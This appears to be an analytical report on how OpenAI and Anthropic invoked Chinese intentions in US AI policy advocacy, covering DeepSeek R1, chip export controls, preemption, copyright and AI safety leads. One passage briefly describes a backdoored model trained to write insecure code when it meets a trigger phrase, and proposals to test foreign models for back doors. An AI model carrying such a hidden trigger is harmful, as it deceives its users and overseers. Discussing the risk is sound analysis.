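# Frontier AI companies' claims about Chinese intentions in US policy advocacy

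## The policy fights and the kinds of claim made about China

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, American frontier companies have made claims to officials in Washington about what China wants from AI, how firmly the Chinese state controls Chinese developers and how little those developers care about safety. They have made these claims while asking for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, federal law to override state AI laws, and their preferred version of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. Much of the argument is about one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1.

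### DeepSeek R1 and the alarm in Washington

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose parent, High-Flyer Capital Management, is known for computerized trading. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the method. Engineers gave an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems with checkable answers. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem, and the training procedure reinforced those that scored above the average of the sixteen. The engineers supplied no worked solutions at this stage. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added further rounds of training to make the answers more readable, more helpful and less harmful. R1 is an open-weight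 model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

R1's low development cost frightened investors. Fortune (2025) reported that, by some estimates, R1 had cost 3% to 5% as much to develop as OpenAI's newest reasoning model. It also came from China, to which the United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips since 2022. If a rival could do this well with fewer and weaker chips, perhaps the chips mattered less than people had thought. Nvidia, which designs most of them, lost about $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry and, in the same remarks, "a positive", because cheaper methods might save American companies money too.

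The reported training cost was partly a misunderstanding. *DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, traced the famous figure of about $5.6 million to 2.788 million hours of chip time at an estimated $2 an hour. That covered only the final pretraining run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the later training. Allen, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, judged DeepSeek's January models comparable to the best American models of the previous summer. He thought they should still serve as a wake-up call but found the media coverage out of proportion to the technical achievement.

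Companies, lawmakers and officials used the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model to argue for quite different policies. Industry and lawmakers floated tighter chip controls, more federal research money and lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. The leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) asked the White House to consider barring federal agencies from acquiring systems based on Chinese models. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. Nvidia cited R1 as an example of what developers could do with chips that complied fully with the export rules.

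### The request for comments on the AI Action Plan

Trump had ordered the Action Plan on January 23, 2025. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on February 6, gave anyone until March 15 to say what should be in it. Each institution could file one response of at most fifteen pages, and the government could reuse the text without attribution. The notice set the plan's goal as sustaining and enhancing "America's AI dominance" and keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The NSF encouraged respondents to suggest concrete policy actions but did not ask them to document their factual statements. Companies therefore had good reason to tie their requests to the contest with China, and little reason to footnote them.

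The White House (2025) received and published more than 10,000 comments. Anthropic filed on March 6 and OpenAI on March 13. Nearly every submission that the law and policy forum Just Security compared expressed concern about China's progress, but the respondents proposed different responses. OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. Anthropic pressed for action against chip smuggling. The Center for Data Innovation warned that export controls were hurting American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". Google did not mention DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

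### Export controls on chips

Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale abroad of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them and sets performance limits for chips. A company must apply for a license to sell a chip above those limits to a restricted country. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" but may well approve them under case-by-case review.

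When the US tightened its export controls in October 2022, Nvidia's leading AI chip was the A100, and its successor, the H100, was coming soon. The controls blocked both, and as of Allen's testimony in 2025, the H100 had never been legally available in China. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, a version of the H100 with the same processing power but slower data exchange, which it could legally sell to Chinese customers. Former government officials told Allen that officials understood the problem by December 2022. BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s.

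Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it is an H100 with fewer processing cores but with fast, high-bandwidth memory, which suits it to inference, the work of running a finished model. The H20 is also useful for the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used to train R1, which consists largely of having a model generate answers, thousands at a time. Anthropic (2025) made this point in its submission when it asked the government to control the H20.

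A third route to computing power runs through other countries. On January 15, 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule to narrow that route. BIS sorted countries into three tiers. Tier I, the United States and 18 partner countries, needed no license for advanced chips. Tier II, most of the rest of the world, needed licenses, which BIS would grant by default up to a cap on the total computing power each company could send to each country. For Tier III, which included China, Russia and North Korea, BIS would refuse licenses by default. The rule also restricted China's access to the trained parameters of the most advanced closed American models. OpenAI and Anthropic filed their comments while the rule was still in place, and both wanted it amended rather than scrapped.

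### Preemption of state AI laws

Under preemption, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced by early March that year. It proposed that companies get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, in exchange for joining a voluntary federal partnership for testing models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the Action Plan could recommend it but not enact it.

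OpenAI connected preemption of state laws to China by writing that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Preemption can also be defended on other grounds, as the Business Roundtable did by citing its members' experience with a patchwork of state privacy laws.

### Main dates, 2025 to 2026

The rules on chips have since moved in both directions.

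- April 2025: the Trump administration required Nvidia to get a license to sell the H20 to China. On April 16 the House committee published a report on DeepSeek, which the law firm Mintz (2025) summarized.
- May 13, 2025: two days before companies had to comply in full, BIS announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. It has not enforced the rule since. But the federal auditor, GAO, found that the announcement was not a final action, and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026.
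- July 2025: the administration published the AI Action Plan.
- August 2025: BIS approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- December 8, 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, for a 25% fee. On January 15, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS issued the matching rule, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain advanced chips.
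- 2026: in January, interest was growing in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips through cloud services, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. The American Action Forum noted that export controls had come to cover such services, and that during 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

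Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the government increasingly using export controls as a tool of foreign policy and less for national security alone. The companies had argued almost entirely on security grounds.

### Four kinds of claim

The companies make four kinds of claim about China, and each needs different evidence. These claims are easy to conflate, often within a sentence or two.

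Claims about capability concern what a Chinese model, firm or country can do, and testing can largely settle them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, made one in *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to a House committee. He reported that, by Anthropic's assessment, R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. He also wrote that R1's release "reaffirmed that China will continue to try to catch-up", which is a claim about intention, and about a country rather than a company. It may very well be true. In 2014, for instance, the Chinese government set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030. But then the evidence is the government's published plan, and a model released by a trading firm's subsidiary adds little to it.

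Claims about control concern who makes a company's decisions. The weak version is that the law allows the government to give the company orders, and the strong version is that the government actually directs it. OpenAI made the weak claim in March 2025, when it wrote that DeepSeek "could be compelled" by the party to manipulate its models. In the next sentence, it called DeepSeek "state-controlled". The legal duty OpenAI mentioned, to comply with demands for user data, supports the weak claim but does not establish the strong one.

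Claims about conduct describe what a firm or its models have done. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's models more willingly produce instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft, which testers can check. It then called this "a reflection of how the CCP views violations of American IP rights", inferring the ruling party's attitude from a model's behavior. That inference requires that the party shaped the model's training or that DeepSeek's engineers absorbed its attitude, and OpenAI offered evidence for neither. In Clark's figures, an updated R1 refused 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons that Anthropic put to it, while two of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Nobody would infer Washington's view of biological weapons from the questions the Claude models let through, which suggests how odd OpenAI's inference is.

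Other claims are about intention, meaning what the Chinese government or a Chinese firm wants, or would do if it could. Published plans, official statements and long patterns of behavior are evidence of intention, though less direct than a test score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful than most in a January 2025 essay quoted by NBC DFW. He wrote that DeepSeek's staff seemed to be "smart, curious researchers" and not adversaries, but that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government", which would act with fewer restraints if it matched the United States in AI. The passage moves from a firm's motives to the state's control of the firm, and then to a prediction about the state. Amodei's case for chip controls relies on the prediction, and his friendly remark about the researchers neither supports nor weakens it.

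### How to test a claim

The same four questions apply to OpenAI, to Anthropic and to their critics.

1. What exactly did the company or critic write, in which document, on what date and in support of which policy?
2. What source did the writer cite for it?
3. What other evidence is there, for or against?
4. Does the recommended policy need the claim to be true?

People in this debate most often skip the fourth question. It applies again to the phrase "state-controlled", which OpenAI used on March 13, 2025, in a passage warning against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure. The only outside page linked there was a Cisco blog post about security risks in DeepSeek and other reasoning models, which is a poor source on who runs the company. The citation is therefore weak, whatever the evidence on ownership and subsidies turns out to show. But the warning could still be sound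 even if the phrase is wrong. A power grid operator has reason to worry if Beijing could order DeepSeek to tamper with a model, and that requires only the weak version of the claim about control.

Supporters of chip controls have more to prove: that the chips make a real difference to what Chinese developers can build, and that the results would be dangerous in the Chinese government's hands. The first claim is about capability. The second requires some view of what that government would do, although a modest one may be enough, since a state's rivals could prefer that its army lack the best AI even if it did not seek world domination. OpenAI's China argument for preemption depends on state laws burdening American developers more than Chinese ones, by enough to matter, and does not require a view of Beijing's motives.

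## OpenAI's case that American AI must beat a state-controlled rival

OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan used all fifteen permitted pages and was signed by Christopher Lehane, then the company's vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) made five groups of requests and tied each to a claim about China. Some of the claims look weak on their own, but together they make a fairly good argument that should be considered as a whole before its parts are criticized.

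### The argument of March 2025

According to Lehane, American companies are approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term is loosely defined, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used it in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) for systems that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Lehane thought the rewards of reaching AGI would be enormous because, in OpenAI's view, the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

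OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Equal gains therefore require multiplying the resources: if one step takes ten times the chips and electricity, two steps take a hundred times. Under such a rule, a country that can command huge sums has a real chance at the lead even if it starts behind. Lehane set out the rule and the warning about China on separate pages and never connected them, but the rule is much of what makes the warning persuasive.

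Lehane warned that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that an authoritarian state can quickly marshal data, energy, technical talent and money. He cited no source for the date. He wrote that the United States is ahead but "our lead is not wide and is narrowing", so the government should act now to ensure that American-led AI prevails.

Lehane cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. He considered the model at best on par with several American models, and notable only as a gauge of the competition. But a single release can show at most how wide the gap is. Showing that it is narrowing requires a second measurement, which Lehane did not give. Anthropic later offered this kind of comparison when it estimated that the lead had shrunk from 18 months to 6.

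OpenAI also presented DeepSeek itself as a danger, calling it "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". On this account, the subsidy lets DeepSeek give its models away, they will spread because they are free, and state control makes that spread a concern. Unless Beijing controls DeepSeek, or could at least give it orders, DeepSeek is a company giving away a good product, which would be a commercial problem for OpenAI but not obviously a security problem for the United States.

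Another of OpenAI's rules of thumb complicates the argument. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. If so, a rival that cannot afford to run today's best systems at scale may be able to in a year or two. A lead would still be worth having, but the government could not secure it permanently, which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's talk of locking in American competitiveness.

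### Five claims and five requests

Lehane listed four "strategic advantages" that China has, which correspond to four of his five chapters of proposals. The claim behind the remaining chapter, on the government's own use of AI, appears in his summary.

| What Lehane wrote about China | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|
| The state can quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money. | Federal support for infrastructure: promises to buy computing power, tax credits, loans, faster permits and a law to speed up power lines |
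| Beijing will spread Chinese AI through the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of building and financing infrastructure abroad. | A revised diffusion rule that opens more countries to American AI, with bans there on Chinese chips and some Chinese models |
| China benefits from American state laws that are easier to enforce against American firms. | Relief from state rules on frontier model security for firms that join a voluntary federal partnership |
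| Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whatever the law is elsewhere. | Protection for the fair use of copyrighted training data |
| The government is moving toward ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military. | Faster security approval and purchasing of AI tools by federal agencies |

OpenAI's requests depend on the argument about China to varying degrees. Lehane complained that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete, and that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice. If those figures are right, they are reasons to speed up both processes regardless of what China does.

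The case for federal money relies more heavily on China. Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds were waiting for AI projects and would "flow to projects backed and shaped by the CCP" if the United States did not move fast. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), had put the sum at $175 billion, with a link to an earlier OpenAI paper. In both documents, OpenAI assumed that investors who passed over American projects would choose Chinese ones, but it offered no evidence for this. Investors could also build in Europe, Japan or the Gulf, or put the money into something other than AI.

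The Blueprint calls some of this support "federal backstops", meaning purchase commitments and help with credit. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to OpenAI that she worried the company was laying the groundwork for government guarantees.

### The revised diffusion rule

Lehane applied two sales terms to the diffusion rule, the Biden administration's three-tier system for chip exports. The "total addressable market" for American AI was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails". He proposed that Washington help as many of these countries as possible commit to doing so.

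He would have kept the three tiers but redrawn them. Tier I, which then covered the United States and 18 partners, would include allies and any other country that committed to democratic AI principles and posed a low risk of passing chips on. He would have removed the caps on each country's computing power. Tier II would shrink to countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China or its allies. China would stay in Tier III, and the government could extend the controls to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, a description that fits the H20.

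If Chinese systems are the likely alternative, each country that American rules shut out is a potential customer for China. This argument does not depend on anyone's secret intentions. Looser rules would also give smugglers more places to work from, so Lehane attached security requirements for data centers. Two of his proposals would have banned Chinese technology in other countries, though their wording leaves much unspecified.

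### Huawei and the bans

OpenAI proposed that American diplomats "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips". It also said that security requirements for Tier I data centers "could include" a ban on Chinese-produced equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend processors, "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks", including intellectual property theft.

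The wording could cover every Chinese model or only those that violate privacy and create risks. It is also unclear whether it covers R1's downloadable weights or only the app and online service that DeepSeek runs itself. The stated reason suggests the service, because its users send their questions to DeepSeek, which is subject to Chinese law. A downloaded copy on a server in the Netherlands sends nothing to China unless its operator arranges for it to. But the rule is for data centers in allied countries, where people would run downloaded copies, which suggests that it covers the weights. Lehane did not settle the matter. Companies could build on R1 under the narrow reading but not under the broad one.

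The comparison with Huawei, which he made twice, does not settle it either. Huawei makes telecommunications equipment as well as chips, and Washington spent years pressing allies to keep that equipment out of their phone networks. The American case needed to show only that Beijing could order Huawei to spy and that Huawei could comply, since network operators rely on the manufacturer for updates and repairs long after the sale. It never depended on proof that Huawei had spied.

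Lehane first used the comparison to discuss critical infrastructure, where he saw "significant risk" in building on DeepSeek's models because the party could compel the company to manipulate them. The comparison fits DeepSeek's online service well, since the company can change the model overnight and see what users type. It fits downloaded weights much less well, because DeepSeek cannot access or change the file after the download. Someone could still have planted a flaw before release, for example by training the model to write insecure code when it meets a certain phrase, and such a flaw could be very hard to find by inspecting the parameters. Lehane's request that best addresses this risk is in another chapter, on preemption, where he proposed that a federal body test foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". Testing models first and banning those that fail would be a natural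 policy for someone who thinks DeepSeek *could* tamper with its models but does not know whether it has.

The second use was about foreign sales. "As with Huawei", Lehane wrote, China will spread systems like DeepSeek's by "coercing countries needing AI tools and nation-building infrastructure funds". He gave no example. Lending to a government that wants to borrow is normally inducement, not coercion, and there is little need for either to spread a model that anyone can download for free. Unlike Huawei, which had to persuade governments and phone companies to buy expensive hardware, DeepSeek only had to post a file. If R1 spreads abroad, its price and quality are enough to explain why, and they are a harder problem for American companies than Belt and Road loans would be.

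### The copyright argument

Fair use is the American doctrine that lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Courts decide case by case, considering factors such as whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market. As of March 2025, they had not settled whether training an AI model on copyrighted text qualifies. OpenAI had a direct stake because The New York Times and others were suing it over such training.

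Lehane first argued the point on its merits. He wrote that OpenAI trains its models to extract patterns from works and create something new, not to reproduce the works for the public, and that this does not erode their commercial value. He credited fair use with much of America's success in AI. The European Union permits text and data mining but lets rights holders opt out, and the British government was leaning toward the same approach. Lehane argued that opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable and hurt small newcomers most.

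OpenAI argued that, given "concerted state support for critical industries and infrastructure projects", there was "little doubt" that Chinese developers would enjoy "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data. If they have that access and American companies lose fair use, OpenAI said, "the race for AI is effectively over". It therefore called fair use "a matter of national security".

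The premise about unfettered access is plausible, but Lehane gave a poor reason for it. A government can subsidize chip factories and power plants and still enforce copyright. China has a copyright law, and its 2023 rules on generative AI services prohibit developers from infringing intellectual property when they train models. Lehane could have argued that officials may not enforce those rules strictly against companies they are proud of. A better reason, which doesn't depend on any view of the Communist Party, is that much of the text American companies train on is on the open web, where anyone can copy it, and an American author would have trouble collecting damages from a Chinese company. Lehane came close to this argument elsewhere in the submission when he wrote that China "already likely has access to all the same data".

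The next step of the argument is weaker, because companies that lose fair use can still pay for the data. OpenAI already had licenses from the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. An adverse ruling would therefore make newspaper archives more expensive and somewhat slower to obtain. Lehane's fear has more substance for the open web, which has millions of separate owners and may be impossible to license in full. Even so, "effectively over" is a very strong claim. It requires the lost data to matter more than all the other advantages American companies have, including better chips and more of them. DeepSeek's work on R1 is mixed evidence on how much the data matters. The model DeepSeek started from had learned from a vast body of text, but its leap in mathematics came from practice without worked solutions to copy.

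The requests are mild by comparison. Lehane listed the lack of a statute that clearly protects AI training among China's advantages, but he did not ask for such a statute. He asked the government to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American firms, to assess how much data those firms can get, to release more government data, and to follow the litigation and weigh in "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

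The last of these could matter a good deal, since the executive branch can file briefs in other people's lawsuits. But competition with China is not among the statutory factors for fair use, so a judge can decide whether training on copyrighted books qualifies without considering it. The China argument was better suited to officials and members of Congress, who can weigh national security against authors' income. Even for them it is uncomfortably broad, because the same reasoning would count against any rule that American firms obey and Chinese firms ignore.

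OpenAI had also hardened its argument quickly. In January's Blueprint, it complained only that "other actors", including developers in other countries, make no effort to respect the owners of intellectual property, so the same content would be used for "the benefit of other economies". It did not name China there or predict that the United States would lose the AI race. Lehane acknowledged that the copyright proposals updated the Blueprint, whereas the other four chapters derived from it.

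### "Democratic AI" before DeepSeek

Most of the framing of these requests predates R1. In July 2024, Altman asked in a Washington Post op-ed, *Who will control the future of AI?*, whether the future would belong to an AI that the United States and its allies spread around the world or to an authoritarian one. "There is no third option", he wrote. He said that the American lead was "far from guaranteed" and that authoritarian governments were willing to spend enormous amounts. According to Fudzilla's *Democratic AI needs to be ready for Authoritarian AI* (2024), Altman also cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. He proposed better security, more infrastructure, a policy of commercial diplomacy and global norms for developing AI. Lehane's submission repeats the first three proposals but reduces the fourth to little more than a line about representing American companies' interests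 in standards bodies and encouraging "pro-growth" safety policies.

The Blueprint followed on January 13, 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. In it, OpenAI called AI "a race America can and must win" and asked for preemption and federal backstops, but did not mention DeepSeek, Huawei or 2030. Lehane was blunter when he told Fox News that one country was building democratic AI and the other was going to build authoritarian AI, and that "this is really like a zero-sum race". ARI's *Star-Spangled AI*, a critical commentary from an advocacy group, called the Blueprint a pivot because two years earlier OpenAI had been stressing the risks of frontier models and the need for government oversight.

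When Lehane presented R1 in March as a sign of how the contest stood, he was adding an example to a case OpenAI had already made. Many of the requests could have stayed the same even if R1 had turned out quite differently, though that does not make the case wrong.

OpenAI's Blueprint gave three principles for democratic AI, which Lehane repeated: a free market; freedom for developers and users to direct the tools, within common-sense standards; and preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. Only the last has much to do with democracy in the ordinary sense, and the list omits elections, courts and public control over AI companies. The chapter on export controls uses "democratic AI systems" even more narrowly, to mean American systems that China may not have. Lehane asked that countries entering Tier I commit to using AI in ways that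 promote their citizens' freedoms, but not that they hold elections.

Lehane wanted to protect people's "freedom of intelligence" both from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". OpenAI can therefore use the same slogan to argue against the Chinese government and against regulation in California.

### From the Senate to the Security Council

OpenAI began to adjust its message the day it filed, with a public summary of the submission that kept the warnings about China but left out DeepSeek and Huawei (OpenAI, 2025). Altman's written Senate testimony of May 8, 2025 went further and named neither China nor DeepSeek, although the hearing was called "Winning the AI Race". He wrote that he wanted an American-led AI to prevail "over an authoritarian one". When Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the race, he said the United States was ahead and China not far behind, according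 to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. He also warned at the hearing against rules that would leave American AI "slowed down" (Fortune, 2025), whereas in his 2023 testimony he had proposed a government agency to license the most powerful models.

OpenAI continued to use sharper language elsewhere. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), its paper for European readers that June, repeated the 2030 goal and referred to China's "autocratic version of AI". In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, which Bloomberg obtained and the Taipei Times (2026) reported, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Because this accusation concerns DeepSeek's conduct, OpenAI can look for evidence of it in its own usage records, which it could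 not do for its earlier claim that DeepSeek was "state-controlled".

By May 2026, at least one of OpenAI's major requests no longer named China. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026) asked for a reserve of government computing power modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He still appealed to democratic values and said that the American lead "cannot be taken for granted", but he referred only to "adversaries".

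In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled the best American ones, and the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models. OpenAI had proposed something close to this for allied data centers sixteen months earlier, but its president, Greg Brockman, now told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, took this as opposition to a ban, though Brockman did not explicitly say he opposed one. OpenAI also signed an industry letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". It was not among the first 25 signers, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that it joined over the following weekend. The letter does not directly mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign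 open-weights letter* pointed out.

OpenAI's two positions are compatible if the ban it proposed in 2025 covered only services that send user data to China. If the ban also covered downloaded weights, OpenAI had largely reversed its position.

The contest between democracies and authoritarians remained central to Altman's pitch that month (Stan, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, 2026). In September, however, OpenAI also called on Washington to work with other countries on global technical standards for frontier AI (ChinaTechNews, *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, 2026). The next day Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, sounded what Capelouto called "cautiously optimistic" about American cooperation with China (*OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*, 2026). The day after that, Altman asked the UN Security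 Council for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

OpenAI also dropped its claim that the American lead was narrow. In an October interview with Politico, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarized in Chinese, Altman said that OpenAI's best unreleased models were far stronger than any Chinese company's best. He is unlikely to know what Chinese companies have not released, so the comparison may overstate OpenAI's lead. He also disliked chip controls that would benefit only Americans, and thought that blocking hardware could not solve the long-term problem because model weights can travel over a network. Huxiu headed this part of its summary with Altman's opposition to zero-sum thinking, although Lehane had called the race zero-sum in January 2025.

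On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, but presented this "national" view alongside a commercial and a human one. Their main fear was now that people would lose control to machines. They proposed that AI labs agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and prove their safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such an agreement is arguably the third option Altman had ruled out in 2024. It would have to include Chinese labs to work, and Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that labs kept to the limits.

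## Anthropic's case for denying China advanced chips

Anthropic has mainly used China to argue for keeping advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese developers, while OpenAI used it to argue for most of what it wanted from Washington. On January 6, 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote in The Wall Street Journal, in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, that by 2027 AI would probably outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science. They asked the incoming administration for strong export controls. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The two also wrote that the first nations to build such systems would gain a strategic advantage, a line Gregory Allen read out on the CSIS podcast *AI Diffusion Framework*.

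R1 could have undermined this argument, since a Chinese company had apparently done very well without many chips. On January 29, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less. In an essay published the same day, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", Amodei concluded that R1 made the controls more important than ever.

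### The argument of January 2025

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes the central passages of the essay. Those passages and the remarks on the Chinese government that NBC DFW quoted form an argument with six steps.

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and several American companies will have what it takes.
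2. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips too.
3. If China gets them, the world will be "bipolar", with such AI in both countries.
4. Even at parity, China could put more talent, capital and attention into military uses of AI. Together with its industrial base, this could give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".
5. If China does not get them, the world will be "unipolar" for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.
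6. The second world is better, because the Chinese government is authoritarian, has violated human rights and has behaved aggressively abroad, and would show less restraint if it matched the United States in AI.

Most of this argument is about computing power. Engineers and customs officers do not need to know Beijing's intentions to judge how many chips a system needs, whether smugglers can move a million of them or whether AI speeds up AI research. Intentions matter to the prediction that Beijing would show less restraint and to the step from parity to a Chinese lead. Amodei wrote that China "could" direct more of its resources to military uses, which is a claim about capability, but the step matters only if China *would* do so, and to a greater extent than the United States. 404 Media objected that American companies were already doing the same thing, citing OpenAI's partnership with the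 weapons maker Anduril.

Amodei's argument does not depend on bad intentions at DeepSeek. He regarded its staff as "beholden to an authoritarian government", not as adversaries. He added in a footnote that the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

In an interview the following week, Amodei gave a fuller case for the claim that only controls can stop China. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he said DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, and that the controls were never meant to prevent purchases of that size. He argued that a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, perhaps close to a hundred billion, and that a trade that large is much harder to hide. He granted that China would probably learn to make competitive chips itself within 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to fall between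 2026 and 2030, so he thought the policy only had to delay China through those years.

The forecast of a bipolar or unipolar world has held up less well. By Anthropic's account, China never got its millions of chips, yet in the summer of 2026 its best models were only six to nine months behind. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and distillation. That may be right, but it would mean that controls on chip sales are not the "only thing" that decides which world results, and Anthropic has added to its requests accordingly.

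### What a lead is for

Amodei had warned for years about the dangers of a race to build AI. In an interview for the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, published on February 5, Schneider (2025) asked him how he had come to favor a policy of staying ahead. Amodei's answer is the most distinctive part of Anthropic's case.

Amodei said that if the United States and China are evenly matched in AI, each has every reason to keep going because the technology is so valuable to its economy and military. Anyone who proposes a safety law in the United States will hear that China would then jump ahead, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct". American companies can at least trust a law to bind their American competitors, but no such law covers both countries. He was skeptical, though not dismissive, of agreements with Beijing.

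A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time for care, while export controls widen the lead without reducing that time. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said. "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making the systems safe. He thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve.

If the leader stops advancing for six months while its rival continues, a two-year lead shrinks to a year and a half. But the lead has never been close to two years since DeepSeek's R1. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from the summer of 2026, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, estimated the lead at six to nine months and thought it would be about 18 months without distillation. OpenAI's Sasha Baker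 guessed around six months.

| Lead at the start | Time spent on safety | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Amodei's example) | 6 months | 18 months |
| 18 months (Chhabra's estimate without distillation) | 6 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | none |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 4½ months |

If the lead were only six months, the same pause would use up all of it and leave the two countries level, which is the situation Amodei wanted to avoid. To keep three quarters of the lead, as in his example, American developers could pause for only six weeks, which is probably too short to solve any serious safety problem.

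One of the calculation's assumptions, that Chinese developers would keep advancing at full speed during an American pause, is probably too pessimistic. If they depend on copying American models, they will slow down when there are no new ones to copy. If they advanced at half speed, a six-month pause would cut a six-month lead to three months. The more Chinese developers rely on distillation, as Anthropic says they do, the less of the lead American companies would lose by slowing down, though Anthropic has not emphasized this.

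A harder problem is that export controls give American developers time to work on safety before China catches up, but don't require them to use it that way. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are racing one another, each will leave it to the others to slow down. So the argument also needs a law that binds all the American developers at once. Amodei recognized this, and by June 2026 he was asking for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with a government power to block their release. But Washington could very well adopt the chip controls alone, and then any safety benefit from the lead would depend on how much care the companies chose to take.

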